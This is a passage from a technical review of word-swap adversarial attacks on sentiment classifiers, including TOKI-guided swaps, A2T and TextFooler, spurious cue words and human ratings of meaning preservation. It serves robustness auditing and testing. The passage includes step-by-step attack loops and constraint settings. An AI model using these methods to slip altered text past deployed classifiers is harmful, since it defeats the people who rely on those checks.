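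- In the majority group, the word happens to help, as in a positive sentence with "spielberg". Performance here fell by about 20% in both datasets.

The classifier does worst on the minority group, so removing the words improves its worst-case performance. For film reviews, this also worked much better than removing strongly weighted words in random order. But the majority group was larger, and performance on the two groups combined went down, so the repair would look like a failure if judged by ordinary test accuracy.

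Cheng and colleagues found that the effect estimate can understate a word's effect when other words in the sentence express the same sentiment. Removing "excellent" from "This movie is excellent and marvelous" leaves a positive sentence, so the word seems to have no effect. They code the labels as 0 and 1, so the largest possible effect is 1. On Kindle reviews, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had as many negative words as positive ones, but 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. Deletion scores can likewise understate the effect of a negative word when the review contains other complaints.

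They propose two other quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a positive sentence would stop being positive without the word. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word would make a negative sentence positive. If the word never pushes the label in the opposite direction, the formulas reduce to

$$PN = 1 - \frac{P(\text{pos} \mid \text{without } w)}{P(\text{pos} \mid \text{with } w)}, \qquad PS = 1 - \frac{P(\text{neg} \mid \text{with } w)}{P(\text{neg} \mid \text{without } w)}$$

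for a given context. Suppose "excellent" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.90 to 0.95. The effect is only 0.05 and the necessity is about 0.05 too, but the sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The word halves the remaining chance of a negative label, which the effect estimate hides.

In practice the gain was modest. Cheng and colleagues measured what share of the words removed by each method people had labelled spurious. With a trained word classifier, the new quantities raised that share from 32% to 46% for film reviews and from 37% to 41% for Kindle reviews. But people had labelled 119 of the 270 Kindle candidates spurious, so removing words at random would give a share of around 44%.

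### Searching across datasets

Wang and Culotta's method requires people to label words before the search begins. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) automates the search and uses people only to check the results. It starts with the words that receive the most attention in a BERT classifier, penalizing rare words, and then filters them twice.

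The first filter runs the same classifier on a second dataset. "Good" and "terrible" should matter for both films and restaurants, whereas "Spielberg" should matter only for films. The filter flags words as possibly spurious if their importance drops sharply from one dataset to the other. It also flags "delicious", which rarely appears in film reviews even though it expresses praise.

The second filter is meant to remove such words from the list of suspected cues. It replaces each listed word with similar words and keeps the original on the list only if the classifier's accuracy changes enough. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

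Three crowdworkers then judged whether each remaining word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows how many of the top 50 words they confirmed as shortcuts.

| Stage | Film reviews (SST-2) | Yelp reviews | Amazon kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores only | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| After comparing datasets | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| After swapping similar words | 32% | 56% | 100% |

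Both filters help, but two thirds of the words on the final list for film reviews are still wrong. The kitchen reviews were an easy case, because product words such as "utensils", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" were already among the classifier's most important words.

The second filter also assumes that a classifier that understands a word will treat its synonyms alike. Synonym attacks succeed because this is often false. In the film review that Alzantot and colleagues attacked, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" helped to flip the prediction, so this test could wrongly flag "terrible" as a shortcut. A word like "through" may have no good synonym to try.

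Ravuru and Srivastava object that the first filter works only if the second dataset lacks the spurious pattern, which they argue is rare when datasets share annotation habits. "Seagal" is unlikely to matter in restaurant reviews, but "through" could correlate with complaints about books, meals and blenders.

Their own search has a different weakness. They ask a language model to propose patterns that recur in the texts but aren't logically necessary for the task, then keep those that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. On SST-2 and IMDB, this mostly returned sentiment words such as "superb" and "excellent", even though they had asked for irrelevant patterns. This is probably because the search used only 5,000 texts, in which a name like "seagal" would rarely appear often enough to pass the statistical test.

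Wang and colleagues also masked the confirmed shortcuts in the training data and retrained the classifiers to see whether this helped in six transfers between film, kitchen and electronics reviews. The largest gain was 1.4 percentage points, for a classifier trained on kitchen reviews and tested on films, and one transfer got slightly worse. Among kitchen reviews that contained shortcut words, the retrained classifier corrected about 24% of the original's mistakes. But its accuracy on all such reviews stayed at 99.15%, so it must have made about as many new mistakes as it fixed.

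Their largest effect came from a different task, telling surgeons from physicians by their biographies. The training data made the classifier likely to rely on gendered words, and the search ranked 9 of the 12 known ones in its top 50. Masking shortcuts during training cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9. The gap narrowed because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%, while accuracy for men fell only from 94.0% to 93.3%.

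### Words that change sides

All these methods put each word on one list or the other, but some words belong on both. Wang and Culotta's example is "joke", which is harmless in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes but negative in "This movie is a joke". They also tried keeping only words from published sentiment lists, which had 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative entries. Across their four datasets, this scored about 0.05 to 0.2 below their own method, partly because general lists miss complaints specific to a product, such as "typo" in a review of an e-book.

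Their word classifier rated "returned" and "halfway" among the most clearly genuine words in Kindle reviews. Neither word is negative in itself, but readers return books they dislike and give up halfway. "Through" may be a similar case, since people slog through boring books. TOKI would probably classify all three as non-keywords for the negative class, because none is close to "negative" in meaning. But they are only partly spurious. A classifier that lowers its estimate when a review contains "halfway" is using a real pattern in book reviews, though it is wrong to apply that pattern to "I was hooked before I was halfway in".

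*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two definitions of a spurious correlation between a single word and a label. Under the first, every such correlation is spurious, because context can change the meaning of any word. Under the second, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. The first is a fair standard for a classifier that is said to understand language, but it is useless for sorting a pool of words, since both "boring" and "seagal" would count as spurious.

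The causal view sorts words better, as long as it is applied to each word in context. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* defines necessity and sufficiency for individual sentences before averaging them. The title "Titanic" is normally neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, but in a review that ranks a film alongside "Titanic", changing the title could change the verdict. Removing "not" often changes the label, but its presence alone doesn't decide it, so "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. Cheng and colleagues concede that "not", "never" and "hardly" can break their assumption that a word pushes the label in only one direction.

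To check any suspected non-keyword, a tester can take some sentences that contain the word, replace it with other words that fit, and have people label both versions without seeing the classifier's prediction. If the labels stay the same for "seagal" but sometimes change for "halfway", only "seagal" is safe to use in the attack.

People can check the non-keyword list by hand because the attack uses only the words with the highest importance, so only those need to be right. Wang and Culotta's lists of strongly weighted words had just 366 entries for film reviews and 270 for Kindle reviews, and their two annotators agreed on 96% of the words they labelled. For a single audit of a positive-or-negative classifier, it makes sense to have TOKI draft the non-keyword list and then have two people strike out negations, praise, complaints and any words they disagree about. Wrongly removing a word leaves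 the attacker with one fewer possible swap, but leaving "masterpiece" on the list produces flips that look like successes even though the classifier has correctly followed a change in the text.

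## Choosing the replacement word

After two people have cleaned the lists, the attacker must put the words into real reviews. The TOKI-guided attack adapts A2T to do this, so it helps to know first how A2T processes a text.

### The loop in A2T

A2T tries to make the predicted class $y$ as improbable as possible, which means maximising $1 - P(y \mid x)$ for a text $x$. Yoo and Qi have it proceed as follows:

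1. Compute the gradient of the model's error once, and rank all the words by it.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up its 20 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings.
3. Discard any neighbour that breaks a constraint. The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it. The whole text must keep a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, and no more than 10% of its words may change.
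4. Run the classifier on each version that remains, and keep the one that gives $y$ the lowest probability.
5. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise move to the next word in the ranking, until the attack runs out of words, edits or queries.

The ranking score for word $x_i$ with embedding $e_i$ is

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \rVert_1$$

where $L$ is the model's error and the double bars with the small 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. When BERT splits a word into pieces, A2T averages over the pieces. The gradient score that Tuck and Verma use adds the pieces up, which favours long and unusual words.

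The neighbours come from "counter-fitted" embeddings, which pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. This matters for sentiment because "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so ordinary embeddings can place them close together.

Yoo and Qi designed the loop for speed. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, A2T took 5,988 seconds and TextFooler took 17,268. Replacing TextFooler's deletion ranking with a gradient ranking cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for about three quarters of the difference. A2T's smaller model for comparing sentences probably explains much of the rest.

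The loop is greedy, meaning that it makes the best swap it can find for one word and never revises it. It also ranks the words only once, on the original text, although the first swap may change how much the others matter. *Searching for a Search Method: Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of search with slower ones. It recommends greedy ranking for long texts or when time is short. Otherwise it recommends beam search, which keeps several partly changed versions at each step, or particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of versions towards one that flips the prediction.

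Step 4 of the published pseudocode adopts the best candidate even if every candidate makes $y$ more probable than the original word did. A new implementation can avoid this by keeping the original word among the candidates.

### What the word pools change

The TOKI-guided attack replaces step 2. It draws candidates from the word pools instead of from a word's synonyms, and chooses them by their similarity to the word and their average importance score for each class. In the first case of the rule, a *keyword swap*, the attack takes a weak keyword from $K_c$, the list for the predicted class $c$. In the second case, a *non-keyword swap*, it takes a strong non-keyword from $F_{c'}$, the list for another class $c'$.

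The pools suit non-keyword swaps better than keyword swaps. A word enters a pool only if it was among the top-scoring words of at least one text, so a "weak" keyword is weak only relative to other strong words. The weakest synonym of "boring" may have no effect on the classifier's prediction, in which case it would be missing from the pool. A2T's list of 20 neighbours could well contain it. A tester could reasonably use ordinary synonyms for keyword swaps and the pools for non-keyword swaps.

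For a non-keyword swap, the pool can supply words that a synonym search would miss. "Spielberg" is not a synonym of "seagal", and A2T has no step that searches for words the classifier associates with praise. A2T has to run the classifier on each candidate to find its effect. An attacker using pools has already learned which words are strongest by scoring the training texts, and can start with those.

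The pool scores are only averages, though, so the attack still has to run the classifier on each altered text.

There is also a trade-off between similarity and score. The non-keyword most similar to the original word may have a score close to zero, and the one with the highest score may be unrelated to it. A pool of a few hundred words often contains no candidate that is both similar and high-scoring, in which case the attacker has to skip the word or relax the similarity limit.

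### A worked example

Take the sentence "The film dragged, and the theatre played music beforehand", and a classifier that adds up fixed word scores. (The sentence and all the scores are invented.) "Dragged" scores −1.2, "theatre" −0.4 and "music" +0.3. The other words score zero. The probability of the positive class for a total $S$ is

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-S}}$$

so a total below zero means a negative label.

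| Text | Verb | Place | "Music" | Total | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "dragged" −1.2 | "theatre" −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.3 | 21% |
| After the keyword swap | "plodded" −0.3 | "theatre" −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 40% |
| After both swaps | "plodded" −0.3 | "cinema" +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 | 65% |

The first case of the rule applies to "dragged" because it is a complaint. The attack replaces it with "plodded", a similar complaint to which the classifier gives little weight. The swap raises the total by 0.9 but can't take it past zero, because "plodded" still counts as negative.

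"Theatre" doesn't express a complaint, but it might have picked up its negative score from reviewers who walked out of one. "Cinema" might have picked up its positive score from admirers who write "a triumph of cinema". Replacing "theatre" with "cinema" is the second case of the rule. The swap raises the total by 1.0 and flips the label, although "theatre" had only a third of the weight of "dragged". In the edited review, the viewer was still bored and still heard music first.

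Neither swap is enough alone. Changing only "theatre" leaves a total of −0.3, or 43% positive. "Music" already helps the attacker and should stay, but a ranking by gradient length ignores signs and could select it for replacement. If the original word isn't among the candidates, the loop might then replace "music" with a less helpful word and lose progress made by earlier swaps.

The example makes the TOKI-guided attack look better in one respect, because "theatre" and "cinema" are near-synonyms. A2T might have found the same swap by trying neighbours. A swap that only the pools could produce would look more like "seagal" and "spielberg", which would change more of what the sentence reports.

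Lam and colleagues' main example of their attack changes "entertaining" to "humorous". Both words are praise, so this is a keyword swap, like "dragged" to "plodded". It shows that the classifier gives different weights to similar praise, but not that a non-keyword from another class can flip a prediction, which is the part of the attack that depends on spurious cue words.

### Two earlier sources of replacement words

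Attackers collected influential words for each class well before TOKI. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017), Liang, Li and colleagues used gradients to find the words that mattered most in each training text, then joined neighbouring ones into phrases. They called the most frequent phrases for each class "hot" phrases.

The result is close to an unsorted word pool. For product reviews, the negative list included "problem", "slow" and "annoying", and the positive list included "great", "easy" and "excellent". But "not" was in the top ten for both classes in the gradient version, and "and" was on the positive list in a version without gradients. One advantage of counting over TOKI's averages is that a word that scores very high in a single review ends up near the bottom of the list.

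Liang and colleagues mostly inserted these phrases instead of replacing existing words with them. In a favourable review of a Spider-Man film, they changed "last summer" to "last boring summer", and the prediction went from 97.8% positive to 90.2% negative. In a complaint about a music player, they added a clause about listeners who might think the design "awesome and amazing", and the prediction went from 99.7% negative to 87.3% positive.

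This attack exploits a genuine keyword, "boring", rather than a spurious cue word. A person sees that the summer was boring and the film was not, but the classifier reacts to the word wherever it appears. Liang and colleagues preserved the meaning by choosing where to put the word, whereas the TOKI-guided attack does so through its choice of word.

Placing words this carefully requires manual work. Liang and colleagues needed about 15 minutes per text, so an audit of 1,000 reviews would take 250 hours. The care seems to have kept the class clear to readers and the changes hard to spot. When 23 students each read ten original and ten altered texts, they assigned the right class to 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the altered texts. They marked 240 places where they suspected a change, but only 12 of those places had been changed.

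Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, used film genres to automate the choice of replacement word. Their example is "hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but a complaint about a horror film. A classifier that ignores genre may treat it as praise in both cases. Putting "hilarious" into a negative review of a horror film could then push the prediction towards positive, while a reader still sees a complaint.

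To find such words, they listed the words distinctive of each class, meaning words that are frequent in its reviews and rare in those of the other class. They did this once for all reviews and once within each genre. For a review that the classifier assigns to class $i$, with $j$ as the opposite class and $k$ as the genre, they add words to the candidate set $\mathcal{P}$ by

$$\mathcal{P} \leftarrow \mathcal{P} \cup (\delta_j \cap \delta_{i,k})$$

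Here $\delta_j$ is the set of words distinctive of the opposite class overall, and $\delta_{i,k}$ is the set of words distinctive of the original class within the genre. "Hilarious" qualifies as a replacement word in a negative horror review if it is distinctive of positive reviews overall but of negative reviews within horror.

Choosing words that appear in both lists serves the same purpose as sorting by meaning in TOKI. A word in $\delta_j$ is likely to shift the classifier's output, and one that is also in $\delta_{i,k}$ can plausibly be swapped in without changing the review's meaning. However, the method needs to know the genre, and both lists are based only on word counts. A word can be distinctive of negative horror reviews because it names a bad film, and readers would take it for a mistake in a review of a different film.

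The candidate set also includes synonyms and typing errors that are real words, such as "god" for "good". The attack goes through the words in order of importance. It deletes a word if it is an influential adverb, puts an adverb before an adjective if the best candidate is an adverb, and otherwise replaces the word. A genre word may replace another word only if both are the same part of speech.

Samanta and Mehta tested this on IMDB reviews of action films, comedies and dramas, against a convolutional network, an older type of classifier.

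| | No attack | Without genre words | With genre words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 57.3% | 32.6% |
| Reviews with a successful change | – | 42.8% | 90.6% |
| Average similarity to the original | – | 0.973 | 0.916 |

Genre words more than doubled the number of successful changes. The accuracy figures understate this effect because the attack also flips wrong labels, which makes them right. If the shares in the table refer to all test reviews, the attack flipped about 89% of the correctly labelled reviews with genre words and about 40% without them. If Samanta and Mehta had attacked only those reviews, accuracy would have fallen to about 8% with genre words.

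Some of these flips changed the meaning of the text or broke its grammar. One published example turns "a real winner" into "a real whiner" and deletes "interesting" from "an interesting 2 hours". Another turns a "plotless comedy" into a "plotless funny". The classifier was also weak to begin with. The ordinary BERT model that Yoo and Qi attacked classified about 94% of IMDB reviews correctly, so the gain from genre words might be smaller against that model.

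### How similar the new word must be

The similarity limit can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. Yoo and Qi ran several attacks on BERT classifiers that had received no special training against them:

| Attack | Source of replacements | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Counter-fitted embeddings | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% |
| A2T with a language model | BERT's guesses for the gap | 76.6% | 37.7% | 47.1% |
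| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |

A2T and TextFooler use the same kind of embeddings, but TextFooler succeeds more than four times as often on short film reviews. Yoo and Qi attribute A2T's low success rates to its strict constraints. TextFooler could also make up to 5,000 queries, compared with 2,000 for A2T, but its looser limits on what counts as a valid change are the more likely reason for most of the gap.

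The language-model version of A2T masks a word and uses BERT to propose replacements. These fit the grammar but may not keep the meaning, since "superb" and "dull" both fit "The film was ___". Yoo and Qi suspect that many of the resulting label flips are not real errors, because the review's meaning has changed and the new label is correct. On IMDB, ordinary A2T flipped RoBERTa's labels less often than BERT's (34.3% against 42.9%), but the language-model version flipped them more often (81.5% against 76.6%). This fits their suspicion, because RoBERTa is generally the more accurate model, and a better classifier should change its label more often when the sentiment has really changed.

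The documentation of TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because a higher success rate could come from a better search, a better source of words or looser constraints. To find out whether word pools help, a tester has to run A2T and the TOKI-guided attack with the same search and constraints, and change only the source of candidate words.

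A control with meaningless replacements is worth adding. A tutorial for TextAttack replaces words with "banana" until a BERT news classifier changes its label, without checking whether the meaning is preserved. This flipped 8 of 10 news items, after changing 18.7% of the words on average. In one item about a card fraud unit, replacing the single word "card" changed the label from science and technology to world news, which is not evidence that "banana" is a cue word for world news. For sentiment, the control could use random words of the same part of speech, and only flips beyond the number these cause would count in favour of the pools.

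The right threshold also depends on the word. A threshold of 0.8 in an embedding space built for synonyms makes sense for "dragged" and "plodded", but less so for "seagal", which has no synonyms. For names, a tester could instead require a replacement of the same kind, such as one director's name for another's. One attack in TextAttack, based on CheckList (a set of behavioural tests for language models), substitutes names in this way, but it doesn't choose them by their link to a class.

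### Parts of speech and stop words

Requiring the replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word takes little compute and prevents errors like "plotless funny". It doesn't guarantee good grammar, because a tagger that labels both words simply as verbs would let "plod" replace "dragged".

The rules on stop words matter more for spurious cue words. TextAttack's implementation of *A2T* does not let the attack replace stop words, a restriction missing from the published description of A2T. By default, TextAttack uses a standard list of stop words from the language toolkit NLTK, which includes "the" and "through" but not "back" or "anything". The default settings would therefore protect two of the four most influential words in the Amazon review that Lam and colleagues examined. An audit using these settings could report that a classifier withstands the attack without ever testing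 replacements for "through".

The tester can solve the problem by supplying a list that keeps the negations but leaves out the suspected cue words. Switching the rule off altogether would be a mistake, because it would also leave "not" and "no" unprotected. The rule is also case-sensitive. The standard list is in lower case, so it doesn't protect "Through" at the start of a sentence, and results can depend on whether the tester converted the texts to lower case.

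Even if the attack allows replacing "through", there may be no suitable replacement, because few prepositions fit any given sentence and the positive pool may contain none of them. "Slogged through it" could become "slogged past it", but that is odd English. Inserting or deleting such words may be the only practical way to test them, though that would no longer be a swap.

### How many words may change

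The effect of a 10% limit on changed words depends on the length of the text. TextAttack rounds the number up, so a review of 215 words allows 22 changes, and the nine-word sentence about the theatre allows one. With one change, the attack on that sentence fails, because neither swap flips the label alone. TextAttack's implementation of A2T allows at least four changes, nearly half the words in that sentence, however short the text is, and the same attack succeeds under that setting.

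An audit of spurious cue words gives clearer results when the attack can change only a few words. If changing "theatre" to "cinema" is enough to flip a review's label, the tester knows which word did it, but if the attack changed 22 words, some keywords and some not, the tester learns little about any of them. The strictest limit is one word. MIT's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* describes a measure of how robust a classifier is to single-word changes, and SP-Attack, a tool that generates altered sentences to test for them. When the attack needs to change more words, the tester should at least record which swaps involved keywords, then undo those swaps to see whether the label stays flipped.

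### Working without gradients

In A2T, only the word ranking needs gradients, and a tester without access to the model's internals can rank the words by deletion instead. TextAttack includes a ranking that replaces each word with an unknown-word token and otherwise follows TextFooler's search.

Liang and colleagues replaced each word with as many spaces as it had characters, to preserve the text's layout for classifiers that read individual characters. BERT ignores extra spaces, so for BERT this is the same as deleting the word. On product reviews, this method and the gradient method shared seven of their top ten hot phrases for the positive class and eight for the negative. Each method also found useful words that the other missed. The replacement method still needed the training texts and the classifier's confidence scores, which an outsider may not have.

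A tester who already has word pools could skip the ranking step and order the words of a new review by their average scores in the pool for the predicted class, which takes no queries. The order will be wrong wherever a word matters more or less than usual in that review. This matters little if the classifier's query limit leaves room to try a few words. A2T needs at most 20 predictions per word, so the 200 queries that Yoo and Qi allow when they use it to generate training examples are enough to try ten words with a full set of candidates.

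## Checking that the changed text still says the same

A flipped label is an error only if a person would still give the changed text its original label. In a favourable review of a vampire film, Samanta and Mehta's attack changed "a real winner" to "a real whiner" and "vicious blood suckers" to "horrible blood suckers". The first change reverses a compliment. The second is harder to judge, because "horrible" vampires could be frightening or just badly acted. But the review still ends with a recommendation to vampire lovers, so many readers would probably call it positive.

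A changed text can keep its label but lose part of its meaning. Some studies ask people to judge the label and others the meaning, and the results differ a lot.

### What the automatic checks miss

An attack can't ask a person about every candidate, so it relies on automatic checks. To compare two texts, a program usually turns each into a single embedding and takes the cosine similarity. A simplified case shows why one word hardly matters. Suppose the embedding of a text is the sum of its word embeddings, which all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An attacker replaces $k$ of the $n$ words with completely unrelated ones. The two sums still share $n-k$ words and each has length $\sqrt{n}$, so

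$$\text{sim} = \frac{n-k}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n}} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

If similarity is scored as the share of words left unchanged, replacing one word gives 0.95 for a 20-word review and 0.995 for a 215-word review. An attacker could replace 21 words of the longer review with unrelated ones and still reach 0.90, the minimum similarity in A2T.

Real sentence encoders are more sophisticated, but Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found much the same behaviour in them. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced up to ten words in each. When the replacements were random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Replacing words with their opposites scored about as high as replacing them with synonyms. These scores compared only the seven words on either side of a swap, and comparing whole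 texts gave even higher scores.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) also found that the version of TextFooler they ran compared each new text with the previous one instead of the original, so small changes could add up. When they changed it to compare with the original at the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

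Comparing the two words directly avoids the problem of length, but ordinary embeddings often place opposites close together. Lam and colleagues give the example of GloVe, in which "cheaper" and "inexpensive" are close to "expensive".

Counter-fitted vectors separate synonyms from opposites well, but they are much worse at ruling out other unsuitable swaps. Chiang and Lee tested how well a similarity threshold in these vectors separates true synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The threshold scored 0.98 against opposites, but only 0.63 against synonyms of the wrong sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, so a stricter threshold tends to favour swaps like "film" to "films" over real synonyms.

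Even some opposites can pass as similar words. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) lists the swapped words that lie closest together in counter-fitted vectors. One attack's list includes "positive" and "negative", a swap that can reverse the sentiment of a text.

The TOKI-guided attack doesn't use these vectors to choose candidates, and Lam and colleagues don't describe any other safeguard against opposites. For keyword swaps, the class list gives some protection, because an opposite like "exciting" shouldn't be among the negative keywords. Non-keyword swaps lack that protection, so the people who clean the lists also need to remove opposites like "inexpensive".

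A part-of-speech check doesn't catch a swap between "winner" and "whiner", since both are nouns. Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 correct sentences and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

Lam and colleagues report only automatic similarity scores for the altered texts, with no human ratings, which weakens the evidence that the TOKI-guided attack preserves meaning. The average scores range from 0.92 to nearly 1 and are mostly slightly above those of the A2T attack. But both attacks discard texts below a minimum similarity, which raises the averages. The TOKI-guided attack also changed fewer words than A2T (7.5 against 9.8 per IMDB review), and changing fewer words raises the similarity score whatever the new words mean.

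In one published example, the attack replaced "depression" with "stressors" in a mental-health post, and the classifier changed its predicted cause of the problem from medication to jobs and careers. A human reader might also be less sure of the original label after that swap.

### What human raters found

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested TextFooler and the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, using 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten people rated each example from 1 to 5 on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for Alzantot's attack. The paper proposes a minimum of 4, which corresponds to "agree".

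Morris and colleagues warn against asking raters how "similar" two texts are, which is the wording in a ready-made form on the crowdsourcing site. People tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual swaps from four attacks. For each attack, ten people rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five people rated each of another 100 pairs shown in a short excerpt of the text. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree" that the swap preserves the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 22% of its swaps scored above 5 without context and 24% with it.

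They then estimated how many whole texts were valid, counting a text as valid only if every swap in it was. If a share $p$ of swaps is valid and a text contains $i$ of them, the chance that all are valid is $p^i$. With $p = 0.24$, this chance is about 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the actual numbers of swaps, they concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

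The calculation assumes that the swaps are independent. The paper acknowledges that this is false but predicts that the true share of valid texts is even lower. The bigger issue is the strict standard, under which one poor synonym disqualifies a long review even if the reviewer's opinion is still unmistakable.

Chiang and Lee reached a similarly bleak result without human raters. They examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text. Another 75% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, as when "around the world" became "around the cosmos". The exact shares are uncertain because an automatic tool identified the word senses. The texts were also news items, not reviews.

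The attacks look much better when people judge only the label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about film and Yelp reviews altered by nine attacks. Each person labelled five altered texts mixed with five originals, and never saw both versions of the same text. They gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals.

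Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But people also disagreed with the labels of 11% of the originals, so the swaps account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

Four attacks appear in both this study and the one by Hauser and colleagues:

| Attack | Swaps rated above 5 of 7 for meaning, in context (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts given the correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
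|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The order is the same in both columns, although the studies used different texts. A TextFooler swap usually damages the meaning but seldom changes the sentiment of the whole review. TextFooler's 85.9% is not significantly below the figure for unaltered texts. BAE takes its replacements from BERT's predictions, and people who judge the sentiment of its texts are close to guessing. This supports Yoo and Qi's suspicion that many flips of this kind are not real errors.

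*Double Perturbation* (2021) also asked raters for the sentiment before and after a synonym swap in 100 successful attacks. The raters' answer stayed the same for 85% of the original texts but only 71% of texts the attack had already altered once, which suggests that damage builds up as an attack makes more changes.

None of these studies rated A2T's output. Its minimum similarity of 0.8 between swapped words is stricter than TextFooler's 0.5. Morris and colleagues had to raise the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for texts before people agreed, on average, that the swaps preserved meaning. This raised TextFooler's average ratings to between 3.94 and 4.18 but cut its success rate by more than 70 percentage points. A2T's swaps therefore probably preserve meaning better than TextFooler's, but still not well enough for many raters.

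The check on individual words limited the attack the most in that experiment. On short film reviews, the stricter attack succeeded 10.6% of the time with all checks in place, 52.9% without the word check, 28.7% without the sentence check, and 11.6% without the grammar check.

Some recent work uses language models instead of people as judges. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering texts without changing their meaning, used Llama-3.3-70B to compare 313 pairs of texts, three times each. The model judged the meaning unchanged in 74% of cases for word-level changes and 100% for formatting changes. The evaluation also measures how many characters changed, because a judge might approve any two texts that look nearly identical.

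*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to assess its attack's output. During the search itself, the attack adds up weighted scores for similarity, grammar, fluency and the number of changed words, so high fluency can make up for a loss of meaning. It is practical to screen every flipped text with a language model, but a tester should first compare the model's judgments with human ratings on a sample.

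### Whether non-keywords are safer to swap

Mozes and colleagues studied how people choose word swaps when they carry out the attack themselves. They analysed 170 IMDB reviews altered by 43 crowdworkers, who saw highlighting that showed how much each word affected the classifier. Of the words the crowdworkers replaced, 22.9% had a sentiment value in a standard word list, compared with 16.5% to 21.8% for four automated attacks on the same reviews.

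People replaced sentiment words slightly more often than programs did, but more than three quarters of all replaced words had no listed sentiment. The true share of sentiment words among the replaced words is probably higher than this count, because sentiment word lists are incomplete.

The analysis covered only texts that independent raters judged to have kept their sentiment. Even so, the swaps people made in these texts include "best" to "worst" and "love" to "hate". Reversing one word in a long review may not change the overall verdict, so a text can pass the raters' check even if one sentence now contradicts the rest.

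One good reason to leave sentiment words alone is that replacing them can change the opinion a review expresses. Morris and colleagues show published TextFooler examples in which "riveting" becomes "baffling" and "powerful" becomes "pompous", both of which turn praise into criticism. Swapping "theatre" for "cinema" leaves every opinion in the review unchanged.

But replacing a word that carries no sentiment can still change what a sentence means. In another of their examples, replacing "hardly" with "just" in "always watchable yet hardly memorable" removed the criticism of the film, and the classifier went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive.

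Changes to facts can matter as much as changes to opinions. Chiang and Lee reprint news items in which TextFooler changed the patients' location from Singapore to Malaysia and a prize from 10 million dollars to 10 billion. In a product review, the complaint may consist entirely of facts. "It stopped working after two days" contains no strongly negative word, and changing "days" to "years" makes it a much milder complaint. Number words are especially risky because Mozes and colleagues list "eight" and "six" among the swapped pairs that are closest in counter-fitted vectors.

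Non-keyword swaps can also produce nonsense. TextFooler changed "a surprisingly romantic ride" into "a surprisingly sappy motorbike". Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, but any reader would suspect that something had gone wrong. People avoid some of this oddness by choosing more common words. In Mozes and colleagues' data, the human replacements were typically about 1.8 times rarer than the originals, compared with 4.5 to 12 times for the automated attacks.

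Swapping non-keywords seems less likely to change the label of a film review, where adjectives express most of the verdict. It seems less safe for product reviews, and for preserving meaning in general. This is a judgement from examples, because none of these studies directly compares swapping keywords with swapping non-keywords.

How much the changed facts matter depends on who is using the attack. Swapping "seagal" for "spielberg" is fine for a tester, but if someone posted the changed review under a Seagal film, readers would notice the wrong name.

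### Rating the texts and recounting the successes

A tester can combine the better parts of these studies into one procedure:

1. Before the attack, at least three people label each original review. The tester drops any review where the majority disagrees with the dataset's label.
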